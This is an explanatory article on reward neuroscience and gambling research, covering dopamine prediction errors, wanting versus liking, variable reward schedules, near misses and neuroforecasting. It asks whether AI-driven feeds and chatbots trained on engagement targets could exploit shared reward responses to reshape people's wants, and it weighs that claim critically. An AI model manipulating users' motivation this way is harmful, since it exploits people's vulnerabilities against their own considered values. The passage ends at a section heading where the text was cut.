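# How AI systems could use the human reward system to shape motivation

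## How reward, wanting and learning work in the brain

The reward system is a set of brain circuits that helps people and other animals learn from rewards and pursue them. Its core consists of the striatum, a structure beneath the cortex, and midbrain neurons that release the chemical dopamine. Many of these neurons project to the striatum. Some of the reward system's responses are similar across people. AI systems that select social media posts, act as chatbots or generate content might be able to find these shared responses and use them to change what people want.

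That claim has five links:

1. People share some reward responses closely enough for one method to work on many of them.
2. A machine can find inputs that trigger those responses.
3. Something gives the machine a reason to do so, such as a training target based on viewing time.
4. The effect on a person's motivation lasts.
5. The effect reaches the person's values, meaning what she endorses on reflection as worth wanting.

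Each link needs its own evidence, because one can hold while another fails. Nearly everyone likes sugar, but that doesn't show that software can find a video with equally wide appeal. A video feed might keep a viewer watching until midnight without changing what he chooses the next day. Someone else might feel a stronger pull towards her phone every month for years, yet think the whole time that it wastes her evenings. A brain scan can show that people respond alike to a picture, but it can't show that the picture changed what they care about.

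### The discovery of brain stimulation reward

In the early 1950s, James Olds noticed that a rat kept returning to the place where it had received electrical stimulation through an electrode deep in its brain. *The Convergence Model of Brain Reward Circuitry* recounts how he and Peter Milner then built an apparatus that let the rat trigger the current itself, and the rat worked for it energetically and persistently. *Dopamine and Beyond* reports that rats will choose this stimulation over food and water. Researchers call the effect brain stimulation reward. Over the following decades, mapping studies and drug experiments led to a consensus that dopamine neurons are crucial to it.

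The electrode experiments gave some reason to doubt that the current felt good, though this was the obvious reading and most neuroscientists by the 1980s took dopamine to be the brain's pleasure chemical. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (Berridge, 2018) describes how rats suddenly began to eat, drink, mate or tend young when experimenters switched on the current without requiring the rats to do anything. Psychiatric patients who pressed a button to stimulate themselves through similar electrodes also felt sudden sexual urges or urges to drink.

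This contradicted the then-prevailing theory of motivation, which held that hunger and thirst were unpleasant and that reward was relief from them. An electrode that made a rat hungrier should therefore have punished it, yet the rat worked to turn the electrode on. Berridge's explanation is that the current made food, water and mates more attractive, and perhaps gave little pleasure of its own. His reasoning is easier to follow if we separate the two roles researchers now assign to dopamine, one in learning and one in motivation.

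### Learning from prediction errors

Leon Kamin's experiments with rats showed that animals need more than closeness in time to link a cue to a reward. Early learning theorists had assumed that closeness was enough. Kamin trained rats until one cue fully predicted an outcome, then added a second cue alongside it, and the rats learned nothing about the second cue. In *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, Dudhabhate and Costa (2026) credit this effect, known as blocking, with establishing surprise as the main driver of learning.

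Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner turned the idea into a formula in the 1970s. For a single cue or action, its simplest form is

V ← V + α(r − V)

Here V is the learned value, the reward that the animal or person has come to expect, and r is the reward that actually arrives. The difference r − V is the reward prediction error. The learning rate α, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much of the error goes into the new estimate. Suppose that α is 0.2, that V starts at 0, and that a reward of 1 follows the cue three times and then fails to come:

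| Trial | Reward r | V before | Error r − V | V after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.36 | 0.64 | 0.488 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.488 | −0.488 | 0.390 |

Each reward closes a fifth of the remaining gap, so the same reward produces less learning each time. Once V reaches 1, the error is zero and learning stops, even if the reward is still pleasant. The full model also explains blocking, because it adds up the predictions of all the cues present. If the old cue already predicts the whole reward, no error remains and nothing is learned about the new cue.

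The formula has no clock in it. It treats each trial as a single event, whereas real cues come seconds or minutes before the reward. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, working on machine learning in the 1980s, extended it to continuous time, and their temporal-difference error is

δ = r + γV(next moment) − V(this moment)

where γ, slightly below 1, discounts rewards that are further off. Take a light that reliably comes before juice. At the moment the light appears there is no juice yet, so r is 0, but the expected reward jumps from nothing to nearly 1 and the error is strongly positive. When the juice arrives the animal already expects it, and the error is close to zero. With training, then, the error moves from the reward to the earliest signal that predicts it.

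In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague showed that dopamine neurons in macaques behave in almost exactly this way. The neurons fired more when juice came unexpectedly. After the monkeys had learned that a visual signal predicted the juice, the neurons fired at the signal instead of at the juice. If the juice then failed to come, their firing dropped below its usual rate. According to Dudhabhate and Costa, between 55 and 80 per cent of the recorded dopamine neurons followed this pattern. Later experiments made it less likely that the firing is just a by-product of learning. When researchers used light to switch on dopamine neurons in rats, the rats learned about a cue that blocking would otherwise have prevented them from learning about.

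The prediction-error account has exceptions. Dopamine neurons behave differently depending on which brain region they project to, and the error-like pattern is clearest in those that reach the nucleus accumbens, a part of the striatum whose activity rises when people anticipate reward. Dopamine there also ramps up as an animal approaches a reward it fully expects. The classical formula does not predict this increase, but a modified version can.

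A more basic challenge concerns the learning rate, α. The standard models leave it as a free number, so they predict that more pairings of cue and reward in an hour will produce more learning. Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, trained thirsty mice to associate a short tone with sugar water. Mice with about 60 seconds between trials needed 94 trials on average before they licked in anticipation, while mice with about 600 seconds needed fewer than nine. Both groups needed the same total training time, so nine out of every ten rewards apparently added nothing to the 60-second group's learning. For gaps from 30 to 600 seconds, doubling the gap roughly halved the number of trials needed. The relationship weakened at an hour, where mice needed 3.6 trials instead of the 1.3 that strict proportionality predicted.

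Burke and colleagues also looked at what happened when the sugar water did not come. In the temporal-difference model, the dopamine response to the cue and the dip when a reward is missing should develop together. In mice that received the reward on only half the trials, the cue response appeared after about 25 unrewarded trials and the dip after about 107. The team prefers a model in which the brain works backwards from each reward to learn which cue tends to come before it, and dopamine controls how much it learns.

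Defenders of prediction error also have evidence, from an experiment that tested the same backward-looking model. Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025), in *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*, trained mice with an odour that was followed by water three times in four. They then gave some mice extra water without warning, and others the same extra water after a different odour. Unannounced water weakened both the licking and the dopamine response to the original odour. Announced water left the licking intact and reduced the dopamine response much less. The backward-looking model predicts that the two groups should respond alike. The temporal-difference formula can explain the difference, because unannounced water raises the value of waiting, so the increase in value when the odour arrives is smaller. *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective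 learning*, a 2026 paper that defends the backward-looking model, calls this conclusion premature because mice may treat the two odours as one kind of signal, in which case announced water would protect what they had learned about the first.

The dispute is unresolved, but both sides accept that a cue that reliably precedes a reward will start to trigger dopamine and action on its own. They disagree about what the dopamine computes and how fast the learning happens. Burke and colleagues' experiments in mice can't show whether their rule extends to people. If it did, packing more rewards into an hour would not by itself strengthen the association. The formula V ← V + α(r − V) remains a useful summary of how expectations change, although the underlying biology is not settled.

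### Wanting without liking

Learned value is an expectation of reward, and a person can have that expectation without pursuing the reward. In the theory that Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson developed at the University of Michigan, wanting turns the expectation into pursuit. Wanting, which they also call incentive salience, is a pull towards a reward or its cue. They distinguish it from liking, the pleasure felt when the reward arrives, and attribute only wanting to dopamine.

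In the 1980s, Berridge accepted the theory that dopamine causes pleasure and meant to confirm it by observing rats' facial reactions to taste. Human infants lick their lips at something sweet and gape at something bitter, and rats make similar faces. If dopamine caused pleasure, rats without it should have stopped making the sweet face. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) reviews experiments on rats that had lost 98 to 99 per cent of the dopamine in their nucleus accumbens and dorsal striatum. These rats never ate, drank or pursued any other reward of their own accord, but they still showed entirely normal signs of liking when experimenters put a sweet solution into their mouths. The faces were not a fixed reflex, because the same rats could learn to find the sweet taste disgusting after experimenters had conditioned them against it.

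Electrodes that activated the dopamine system made rats eat far more eagerly but did not increase their expressions of liking. Berridge found that opioid and related signalling raises liking when it occurs in a few small "hedonic hotspots", each about a cubic millimetre in a rat's brain. Drugs injected there doubled or tripled the liking reactions to sweetness, while dopamine in the same places raised only wanting. He suggests that this small and fragile circuitry may be one reason intense pleasures are rarer than intense desires.

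For about ten years, most of the evidence about pleasure came from rats' facial expressions, which are an indirect measure. Human studies began to appear around 2000. Drugs that block dopamine receptors lowered people's ratings of how much they wanted more of a food or drug, but didn't change their ratings of how much they liked it. L-DOPA, a medicine that raises dopamine, does not make ordinary people report more pleasure, though dopamine drugs can set off compulsive gambling or shopping in some patients with Parkinson's disease. Robinson and Berridge are judging their own theory here, and they acknowledge that some prominent addiction researchers still write as though a loss of dopamine dulled pleasure. But the evidence that wanting and liking are separate comes from lesions, stimulation and drugs, in both rats and people, and the older theory has trouble explaining all of these results.

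Wanting also differs from learned value, as one of Berridge's experiments shows. Rats learned that a lever signalled a solution as salty as the Dead Sea, and they came to avoid the lever. The experimenters then induced a salt hunger that the rats had never experienced before. The lever attracted the rats at once, before they could learn that the salt would now taste good. Under the simple formula, V should still have been low. The pull of a cue therefore depends on the animal's current state as well as on what it has learned from past rewards. Robinson and Berridge add that stress and emotional excitement can strengthen this pull.

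People can misjudge their own wanting. In a study that Robinson and Berridge recount, cocaine users could press one button for a very low dose of the drug or another for salt water. They said both buttons were worthless and often insisted that they had sampled the two equally, but they had pressed the cocaine button more. Such findings matter for engagement, the use of a product as measured by clicks, viewing time or return visits. Engagement measures pursuit, so the count of a person's visits is the same whether she returns because she enjoys the product or because a cue prompts her to.

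### Habits and goals

People easily confuse the pull of a cue with habit. Psychologists call an action goal-directed if the person or animal performs it with the outcome in mind, and a habit if a familiar situation triggers it regardless of the outcome. Robinson and Berridge retell a story about the psychologist Edwin Guthrie, who was telling a visitor that eating an apple was a splendid way to avoid smoking when the visitor pointed out that Guthrie was smoking. Guthrie had always lit a cigarette after eating, and finishing the apple had triggered the habit.

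The usual laboratory test for habit is to make the reward less valuable. *Demonstrating and disrupting well-learned habits* describes a version in which a hungry rat learns to press a lever for food and then eats its fill for free. The experimenter then returns the rat to the lever, which no longer delivers food. If the rat presses less, it has taken the food's lower value into account, but if it keeps pressing as before, it counts as acting from habit.

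Long training can produce habits of this sort in rats, though *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* points to many studies in which actions stayed goal-directed after extensive practice. The effect has been hard to produce in people. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) reported five failed attempts. *The evaluation of devaluation* (Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2026) argues that the test can also make a goal-directed action look like a habit if the experimenter has not really made the reward worthless to the participant.

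Robinson and Berridge object to the test for a different reason. Persistence after a reward has lost its value shows only that the reward's present value isn't controlling the action. A strong want triggered by a cue could equally sustain it. They also note that people with addictions often have to find money, find a seller and negotiate a deal under difficult conditions, which takes daily improvisation rather than a fixed routine. Someone who opens an app forty times a day may likewise be acting on a habit or a strong want, or she may have many messages to answer, and the remedies would differ. Removing a cue might stop the habit, but it would do little for someone who goes looking for the reward.

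### Wants and values

Berridge distinguishes the urge a cue triggers from what he calls cognitive wanting, a desire based on memories and on expectations about what an action will bring. The two usually occur together, and the urge makes the desire more urgent. In addiction they can conflict, so that a person feels an intense urge to take a drug while sincerely wanting to quit and no longer expecting to enjoy it much.

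A person's values differ from cognitive wanting. Someone may plan carefully to get revenge, with the outcome clearly in mind, and still decide on reflection that they would rather not be a person who wants it. Learned value, the V of the formula, differs even more from a person's values. It is a forecast of reward, and it can rise for a slot machine even in someone who despises gambling. Repeated reward can therefore raise V and strengthen the pull of a cue without changing the person's values. It might also change those values over time, for instance if the person comes to approve of what they find themselves doing. Whether that approval is their own or the product of manipulation is a separate question.

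The brain evidence can't settle how often that happens. Lever presses and dopamine recordings don't show what someone judges to be worth wanting, so researchers who study values have to ask people. Their answers can also mislead. Berridge cites evidence that people sometimes construct false reasons when they try to explain their choices, and the cocaine users who misdescribed their own button presses were sincere.

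## Reward patterns that keep people going

How long people pursue a reward depends on its schedule as well as its size. A reward schedule is the rule that determines which actions earn a reward and how often. Casinos used reward schedules long before software recommended videos, so much of the evidence comes from gambling experiments and from animals working for food.

### Unpredictable rewards

In a Skinner box, a laboratory chamber with a lever and a food dispenser, the experimenter sets a schedule that determines which presses produce food, such as every press or every tenth. On a variable-ratio schedule, the number of presses needed for each reward varies around an average. Slot machines use a version called random ratio, in which each play has the same chance of winning however long the player has been losing. Charles Ferster and B. F. Skinner catalogued the effects of such schedules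 in their 1957 book *Schedules of Reinforcement*. *Vitality structures in ‘addictive’ game design* quotes Skinner's remark that their power had "long been known to the proprietors of gambling establishments".

*Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity* summarises the classic findings that an action rewarded every time develops quickly and fades quickly once the reward stops, while an action rewarded on a variable-ratio schedule is performed at a higher and steadier rate and takes much longer to fade. Psychologists use the term extinction for the withdrawal of reward together with the decline in the action that follows. *Avian Emotions* describes the partial reinforcement extinction effect, the extra persistence after irregular reward, as ubiquitous across many species and conditions.

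Probability explains part of the effect. If each try has a one in ten chance of being rewarded, the chance that the next 20 tries all fail is 0.9 to the power of 20, or about 12 per cent, so 20 failures in a row are weak evidence that the rewards have ended. But if every try used to be rewarded, a single failure is enough to show that something has changed.

| Chance that a try pays | Chance that the next 20 tries all fail | Failures in a row needed before such a run has less than a 5% chance |
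|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 1 |
| 50% | about 1 in a million | 5 |
| 10% | 12% | 29 |
| 1% | 82% | 299 |

The learning rule V ← V + α(r − V) does not produce this persistence by itself. With α at 0.2, each unrewarded try removes a fifth of V, whether V started at 1 or at 0.1. Someone who had been rewarded on every try would start from the higher value and should carry on longer, but in fact they give up sooner. *Affective–associative two-process theory* sets out one explanation, that animals respond to the number of expected rewards that have failed to arrive. If one try in ten used to be rewarded, ten unrewarded tries amount to only one missing reward. Another explanation is that animals on irregular schedules learn that failures come before rewards, so a failure becomes a reason to try again.

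People show the effect too, at least on a simulated slot machine. In *Why are Some Games More Addictive than Others*, James, O'Malley and Tunney (2016) gave 122 people the choice to gamble or skip on each trial. The machine paid out on either 30 or 70 per cent of plays, with a gap of either 3 or 10 seconds between plays. Once a player had won £10, the machine stopped paying for 50 trials without warning. Players used to the lower win rate kept gambling longer, particularly if they were also used to the 10-second gap. While the machine was still paying, however, players with the higher win rate gambled more.

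The comparison is imperfect because the groups also differed in how much they had played. Given the machine's odds, a player needed about 76 gambles to reach £10 at the high win rate and about 256 at the low one. The team also excluded three people who quit almost as soon as the wins stopped, all from the group with the low win rate and the long gap. But the result agrees with decades of animal research, and the general finding that irregular reward slows extinction is among the best supported in this area.

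### Dopamine and uncertainty

A more speculative idea is that uncertainty is itself rewarding. In 2003 Christopher Fiorillo and colleagues reported an experiment in which monkeys saw pictures that indicated their chance of receiving juice two seconds later. According to *Explicit neural signals reflecting reward uncertainty*, the experiment used two macaques and five pictures, which stood for chances of 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 per cent. Dopamine neurons responded to the picture more strongly when juice was more likely, as expected under the prediction-error account. Their average activity then climbed during the wait, and climbed most when the chance was 50 per cent and the outcome was hardest to predict. Fiorillo's team proposed that this rise signalled uncertainty and might help explain the appeal of gambling.

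Niv, Duff and Dayan (2005), in *Dopamine, uncertainty and TD learning*, traced the ramp to the way researchers average their recordings. Dopamine neurons fire only two to four times a second at rest. A reward that is better than expected can raise their firing by about 270 per cent, but a disappointment can lower it by only about 55 per cent, because firing can't fall below zero. When the chance of juice is 50 per cent, good and bad surprises are equally common and should cancel out, but firing drops so little after the bad ones that the average over many trials is positive. As learning moves the errors back from the reward towards the picture, the average forms a ramp, even if no single trial contains one.

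Niv and colleagues could also cite a result that is hard to explain if the ramp signals uncertainty. When the picture vanished some time before the juice was due, the monkeys had to judge the timing themselves. That should have made them more uncertain, but the ramp shrank or disappeared. They added that the ramp can't explain why anyone would choose the gamble, because it begins after the picture appears and the picture doesn't predict it.

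Other neurons seem to track uncertainty. *A neural network for information seeking* reports cells in the monkey cortex, striatum and pallidum whose activity ramps up before uncertain rewards and stays much lower before certain ones. These cells aren't part of the dopamine system, and their existence doesn't show that uncertainty feels rewarding. For a prize of fixed size, uncertainty is also greatest when the chance of winning is 50 per cent, but James and colleagues put the chance of a win on a mechanical three-reel machine at 9 per cent. Gamblers' persistence is observed in their behaviour, so it doesn't depend on how the dispute over dopamine neurons is resolved.

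### Near misses

In a game of chance, a near miss is a loss that looks almost like a win, such as two cherries and a lemon on a machine that pays for three cherries. It gives no information about the next play. *The Near-Miss Effect in Slot Machines* (Pisklak, Yong and Spetch, 2019) explains that a modern machine runs through about 1,000 random values a second and that the timing of the bet determines the result. Manufacturers can still make near misses common. *The Effect of Losses Disguised as Wins and Near Misses* describes "virtual reels", which bias the display towards symbols next to the jackpot.

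Near misses are useful feedback in games of skill. A basketball player whose free throw hits the rim has reason to repeat roughly what she just did. Clark, Lawrence and colleagues (2009), in *Gambling Near-Misses Enhance Motivation to Gamble and Recruit Win-Related Brain Circuitry*, suggest that gambling machines may exploit a learning system that evolved for such skills. They gave 40 volunteers a two-reel game that paid 50 pence on one trial in six and produced a near miss on one in three. The player picked the symbol to bet on in some trials, and the computer picked it in others.

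When players had picked the symbol themselves, near misses felt worse than clear misses but increased their wish to keep playing, as one would expect if wanting and liking are separate. Near misses did not increase that wish when the computer had picked. In a second experiment, 15 people played in a brain scanner. Near misses produced more activity than clear misses in the ventral striatum and the anterior insula, which both also responded to wins. The striatum responded to near misses regardless of who had picked the symbol, so its activity alone can't explain the wish to continue, which depended on the player having picked.

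Clark and colleagues measured how much people said they wanted to keep playing, and cited earlier experiments as evidence that near misses prolong play. Pisklak and colleagues found serious faults in those experiments. In the best known, by Kassinove and Schare, near misses made up 15, 30 or 45 per cent of plays for different groups. After the wins stopped, the 30 per cent group played about ten more times on average, compared with six or seven for the other two groups. The number of extra plays varied so much between players that a few unusually persistent ones could have produced the gap, and the test phase contained no near misses at all. In another well-known study, by Côté and colleagues, a near miss came before every win, so players who saw one had a 75 per cent chance of winning next time, whereas near misses on real machines do not predict wins.

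In their own tests, Pisklak and colleagues had 178 people play 300 rounds of a simple game in which one round in five was a win. Then, without telling the players, they replaced the wins with either near misses, in which the first two circles matched, or "far misses", in which the last two matched. The two groups did not differ significantly in how long they kept playing, and neither did pigeons in two similar experiments. The human data favoured "no difference" by only about 2.4 to 1, so a modest effect remains possible. Pigeons may also be a poor guide to human behaviour here, because *Macphail (1987) Revisited* reports that people prefer machines with more near misses when the odds are equal, whereas pigeons tend to avoid them.

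The two sides are partly arguing about different outcomes. Near misses can increase how much players say they want to continue, at least briefly and when they feel in control. It is doubtful that near misses make people play longer, although *Investigating Outcome Types and Betting Strategies in Roulette* presents the 30 per cent result as established. People can also learn to see near misses differently. In *Derived Relations and Attentional Bias for Near-Misses in Slot Machines*, recreational gamblers who learned to equate a near miss with a loss paid less attention to near misses than those who learned to link them with "almost".

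### Losses presented as wins

Older slot machines offer one line of symbols to bet on, while newer ones may offer 20 or more at once. *Dark Flow, Depression and Multiline Slot Machine Play* gives the example of a player who bets one cent on each of 20 lines and gets 15 cents back. She has lost five cents, but the machine plays much the same sounds and animations as it does for a win. Researchers call this a loss disguised as a win.

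What the player learns depends on whether the 15 cents returned or the net result counts as the reward. The net result is a loss, so it should teach her to expect less from the machine. The celebration pushes her towards counting the 15 cents, which makes the play a success. It also makes rewards seem more frequent than they are, which hides how fast she is losing money.

In *Measuring Gamblers' Behaviour*, Scarfe, Stange and Dixon (2020) used a realistic simulator to test the role of sound. They measured how long players paused before the next spin, because gamblers pause differently after wins and losses. With the usual cheerful sounds, players tend to treat disguised losses as wins. When a negative sound played after both disguised and ordinary losses, players' pauses after the two became more alike. This is good evidence that presentation changes how people react to a single outcome,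 but weaker evidence about how much a gambler spends over a month, which the experiment did not measure.

### Cues and automatic value

Lights and sounds that accompany a reward can themselves become attractive, as the lever that signalled salt did for Berridge's rats. Pisklak and colleagues' third experiment shows how strong and how limited this attraction can be. Pigeons pecked a white circle, and half their pecks earned food. After each successful peck, a coloured disc higher on the screen signalled that food was coming. After the other pecks, a disc of another colour signalled that it was not. About 99 per cent of the birds' pecks at the discs went to the food colour, although nobody had trained them to peck the discs and doing so had no effect.

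The team then stopped the food and showed the food colour on either 80 or 20 per cent of trials. The birds worked the white circle for equally long in both conditions. They had been attracted to the cue, but it didn't prolong the work that used to produce food. This suggests that extinction tests may be poor at detecting whether a signal is rewarding. It undermines the older near-miss studies that used such tests, and weakens Pisklak and colleagues' own null results for the same reason.

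*Automatic value learning results in counterproductive human behavior* (Ben-Artzi, Pereg and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people ignore a cue once they know it doesn't affect the reward. In the experiment, 504 online participants repeatedly chose between two coloured shapes to win coins worth real money. Each colour had its own slowly changing chance of paying out, and the computer placed the shapes on the left or right at random. The experimenters told everyone that the side didn't matter and required a perfect score on a quiz about the rules before anyone could begin. Half the participants also heard a story explaining why the side didn't matter, in which the shapes were leaves scattered by the wind and the wizard who bought them cared only about colour.

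The clearest evidence comes from trials on which both colours differed from those on the trial before. The previous coin should then have had no influence on which side people chose. With the plain instructions, people picked the same side again 48 per cent of the time after a reward and 43 per cent after no reward. With the story, the figures were 47 and 44 per cent. Ben-Artzi and colleagues also fitted a model in which the pull of an option is

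λ × V(colour) + (1 − λ) × V(side)

where λ would be 1 for someone who ignored the side completely. The typical estimate was 0.87 with the plain instructions and 0.94 with the story. People mostly followed the rule they had learned, but a small part of each choice still depended on where earlier rewards had happened to appear.

Practice did not help another 158 people who played 600 trials over three days. Their λ was 0.89 on the first day and 0.83 on the third. The effect was larger when the team swapped the roles, so that position determined the reward and colour was irrelevant. People then repeated a colour 61 per cent of the time after a reward and 47 per cent after none. Two further experiments hid the chosen feature while the coin appeared, to check that people weren't just linking the coin with whatever they saw beside it. The gaps between repeating after a reward and after none were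 still 6 and 12 percentage points.

Participants who gave more weight to the irrelevant feature chose the better option less often, which cost them money. The correlation between λ and accuracy was 0.41 in the first experiment and 0.65 in the three-day one. Simulated players showed the same relationship, which makes it more likely that the learning caused the errors. The effect was stronger in people with less working memory capacity.

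It is less clear whether this learning is strictly automatic. Ben-Artzi and colleagues did not measure awareness or effort, and they acknowledge that the losses may have been too small to make suppressing the tendency worthwhile. Sundvall and Dyson (2022), in *Breaking the bonds of reinforcement*, found that people can act against reinforcement when they benefit from doing so. Their 40 participants played rock, paper, scissors against a computer that they could beat only by dropping a move that had just won and repeating one that had just drawn. Participants learned to do this and won 49 per cent of rounds, compared with 33 per cent against an opponent without a pattern. Knowing the rule may therefore not be enough to remove a learned tendency, but a clear benefit from resisting it can help.

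These experiments concern small biases in choices between shapes and moves. By extension, someone might come to favour pulling down on a screen because messages have often followed the gesture, even if she knows it has no effect on which messages have arrived. The results don't suggest that she would also value the gesture.

### Exaggerated stimuli and social approval

The patterns so far depend on how rewards follow actions, but a stimulus can also be strong because it exaggerates something an animal already responds to. The zoologist Niko Tinbergen studied herring gull chicks, which beg for food by pecking at the red spot on a parent's bill. The chicks pecked more at a thin red rod with white bands than at a realistic model of the parent's head. Biologists call an exaggerated stimulus like the rod a supernormal stimulus. Chicks respond this way soon after hatching, so the effect requires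 little learning and no unpredictable reward schedule.

Sweets and heavily edited faces are the usual human examples. The comparison is plausible, but people's tastes depend far more on experience than a chick's pecking does. The gull experiments show that the strongest trigger need not look realistic, so a search limited to copies of natural examples could miss it, but they can't show how much further a machine could push a human response.

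Social approval is a reward that other people supply. Clark and colleagues cite earlier studies in which the same striatal and frontal circuit responded to money, fruit juice, drugs and gaining a good reputation. If approval works as a reward, it can enter the learning rule as r, and people should repeat whatever earned it. It also tends to come irregularly, since nobody knows in advance who will praise a joke or a photograph. But overlapping brain activity doesn't show that approval makes people persist the way a slot machine does. People also care about approval for a reason that doesn't apply to a coin, since they can learn from approval how they stand with their friends.

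### Missing stopping points

A rat that gets food for every lever press will usually stop when it is full. Meals and chapters also have an end, where a person can decide whether to continue. Slot machines and endless feeds have no such stopping point, and unpredictable rewards make it harder to find one, because a single unrewarded try doesn't mean the rewards are over.

The gambling experiments offer a few hints that stopping points matter. The three people whom James and colleagues excluded said afterwards that they had treated £10 as a target, and they quit when they reached it or to avoid falling below it. In Pisklak and colleagues' human experiment, 40 per cent of the 296 recruits cashed out before the wins stopped, although they were still making money. People can evidently set their own stopping points, but neither experiment compared a game that had an ending with one that did not,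 so the results can't be used to estimate how much longer people keep going when a game has no ending.

### Comparing phones with slot machines

Commentators often compare phones to slot machines. In *Co-Creative Vulnerability*, a 2026 position paper, Morgan and Ackerman liken the occasional excellent post in a feed to the irregular food in a Skinner box, and a chatbot's praise to the flashing lights of a video game. They present no data of their own and call for user studies. Experiments support the separate parts of the comparison, showing that behavior rewarded irregularly takes longer to fade once the rewards stop, and that winning sounds change how people react to losses. Extending these findings from coins and food pellets to posts and messages is largely reasoning by analogy, although researchers have fitted reward-learning models to records of people posting for likes.

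The slot machine analogy fits some uses of a phone better than others. Swiping through a feed resembles a ratio schedule, because each swipe might bring something good and more swipes bring more of it. Checking for messages follows what psychologists call an interval schedule, because messages arrive over time regardless of how often someone looks. Checking can also be informative, unlike pulling a slot machine's lever, because a message may already be waiting.

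The partial reinforcement extinction effect also fits feeds poorly because it describes what people do after rewards stop, while a working feed keeps supplying them. In James and colleagues' experiment, a higher win rate led to more play while the machine was paying. If feeds work the same way, frequent good posts should keep people scrolling longer than rare ones. A direct test would give two groups the same posts, with the good ones at regular positions for one group and at random positions for the other, and compare how long each group kept scrolling, both while the good posts continued and after they ran out.

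## How far reward responses are shared between people

Most of the experiments on gambling and cues compared group averages, and an average can rise even if some people in the group don't respond at all. For one method to work on many people, they must have a shared susceptibility, meaning that they respond similarly enough to some reward pattern. They could be alike in what attracts them, so that the same video appeals to nearly everyone. They could also learn from rewards in the same way while wanting different things. Brain scans offer some evidence about common attractions, and a choice experiment in 11 countries does the same for common ways of learning. Drugs that act on dopamine provide a more direct test because they affect the same brain system in thousands of patients.

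### Forecasting a crowd's choices from a few brains

Neuroforecasting uses the brain activity of a few people to predict what a much larger group will choose. Typically, researchers scan the brains of about 30 volunteers as they listen to songs or look at adverts or products. The researchers score each item by averaging the activity in one brain region across the volunteers, then check whether items with higher scores do better with the public.

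Genevsky, Yoon and Knutson (2017), in *When Brain Beats Behavior*, studied 36 documentary films seeking money on the crowdfunding website Kickstarter. Thirty people in a scanner saw a picture and a short description of each film and decided whether to fund it, knowing that one of their decisions would count for real. Activity in the nucleus accumbens and the medial prefrontal cortex, an area behind the forehead that helps people weigh different considerations, predicted whether a volunteer would fund a film. Weeks later, 18 of the films had reached their funding goals. Only activity in the nucleus accumbens forecast which ones; activity in the medial prefrontal cortex and the volunteers' own choices did not. A second study with 32 people and another 36 projects found the same pattern.

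One volunteer in the first study agreed to fund only 3 of the 36 films, while another agreed to fund 27. Any response common to the volunteers would have to exist despite such wide disagreement.

### The shared and individual parts of a choice

Genevsky, Tong and Knutson (2025), in *Neuroforecasting reveals generalizable components of choice*, explain the result with a model from economics:

U = shared part + individual part

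The total value a person places on an option is made up of a shared part, which is the same for everyone considering that option, and an individual part, which is specific to that person. Suppose a film about a rock band has a shared value of 2, and its subject adds 3 for a typical student and subtracts 3 for a typical pensioner. Students would value the film at 5 on average and pensioners at −1, so a forecaster who asked only students would badly misjudge the pensioners' response. A measure of the shared part alone would give 2 for both groups. Individual parts tend to cancel out when averaged over a large, representative sample, but some of their effect remains if the sample is small or unrepresentative.

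Genevsky and colleagues propose that the nucleus accumbens reflects an early emotional reaction, which people largely share, and that the medial prefrontal cortex adds memories and circumstances that differ from person to person. A final choice combines both. If they are right, activity in volunteers' nucleus accumbens should forecast strangers' choices better than the volunteers' own choices do, especially if the strangers are unlike the volunteers.

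To test this, the team took scans from two earlier experiments, one with crowdfunding projects and one with short YouTube clips from science and animal channels. They then recruited new participants online. The crowdfunding participants saw the projects in pairs and picked the one they preferred. The video participants watched the first 15 seconds of each clip and said whether they would like to keep watching.

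| | Crowdfunding | Videos |
|---|---|---|
| People scanned | 37 | 40 |
| People in the final analysis | 32 | 33 |
| Projects or videos | 36 | 32 |
| Online participants | 2,956 | 992 |
| Variance explained by the scanned group's own choices | 0.10 | 0.005 |
| Variance explained by brain activity | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Variance explained by both together | 0.31 | 0.23 |
| Agreement between people, nucleus accumbens | 0.44 | 0.41 |
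| Agreement between people, medial prefrontal cortex | 0.27 | 0.20 |

Variance explained is the share of the differences in popularity between items that a model accounts for. Brain activity accounted for about a quarter of those differences in one experiment and a fifth in the other, and in both the predictive power came mainly from the nucleus accumbens. The comparison slightly favors the brain model, because it used two brain regions as predictors and the choice model had only one predictor. The standard correction for this lowers the brain figures to about 21% and 16%, and the crowdfunding figure for choices to about 7%.

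The team then ranked the online participants by how closely they resembled the scanned group in characteristics such as age, sex, education and employment, and split them into quarters. In the crowdfunding experiment, the scanned group's own choices explained 19 per cent of the variance in the most similar quarter and 8 per cent in the least similar. Their brain activity explained 21 per cent in the most similar quarter and 23 per cent in the least similar. For the videos, brain activity explained 19 and 23 per cent respectively.

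The forecast from brain activity therefore still worked for people who were demographically unlike the volunteers. The evidence is weaker that forecasts from choices get worse as demographic differences grow, because in the video experiment these forecasts were already inaccurate for the most similar quarter. All the online participants also came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for paid online tasks, so even the least similar quarter covers only a narrow range of people.

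### How alike two people's brain responses are

The agreement figures of 0.44 and 0.41 are easy to misread as the correlation between any two people's responses. The F statistics published with them suggest that they describe group averages instead. A common formula for the reliability of an average is

agreement = 1 − 1/F

and the reported F values for the nucleus accumbens, 1.82 and 1.70, give 0.45 and 0.41. On this reading, 0.44 is roughly the correlation to expect between the average response of these 32 people and the average of another 32. The matching formula for two single individuals, (F − 1)/(F − 1 + number of people), gives only about 0.02.

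Scanner recordings of a single viewing are very noisy, so people's true responses are presumably more alike than the recordings suggest. Still, one person's scan would be almost useless for predicting how the next person will respond to the same film. The shared signal becomes detectable only after averaging across people. When Genevsky and colleagues repeatedly drew smaller groups from their volunteers, the typical forecast became statistically significant at 14 people for the crowdfunding projects and 23 for the videos.

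Agreement was statistically significant in the nucleus accumbens but not in the medial prefrontal cortex. That alone doesn't show that the two brain regions differ.

### Limits of neuroforecasting

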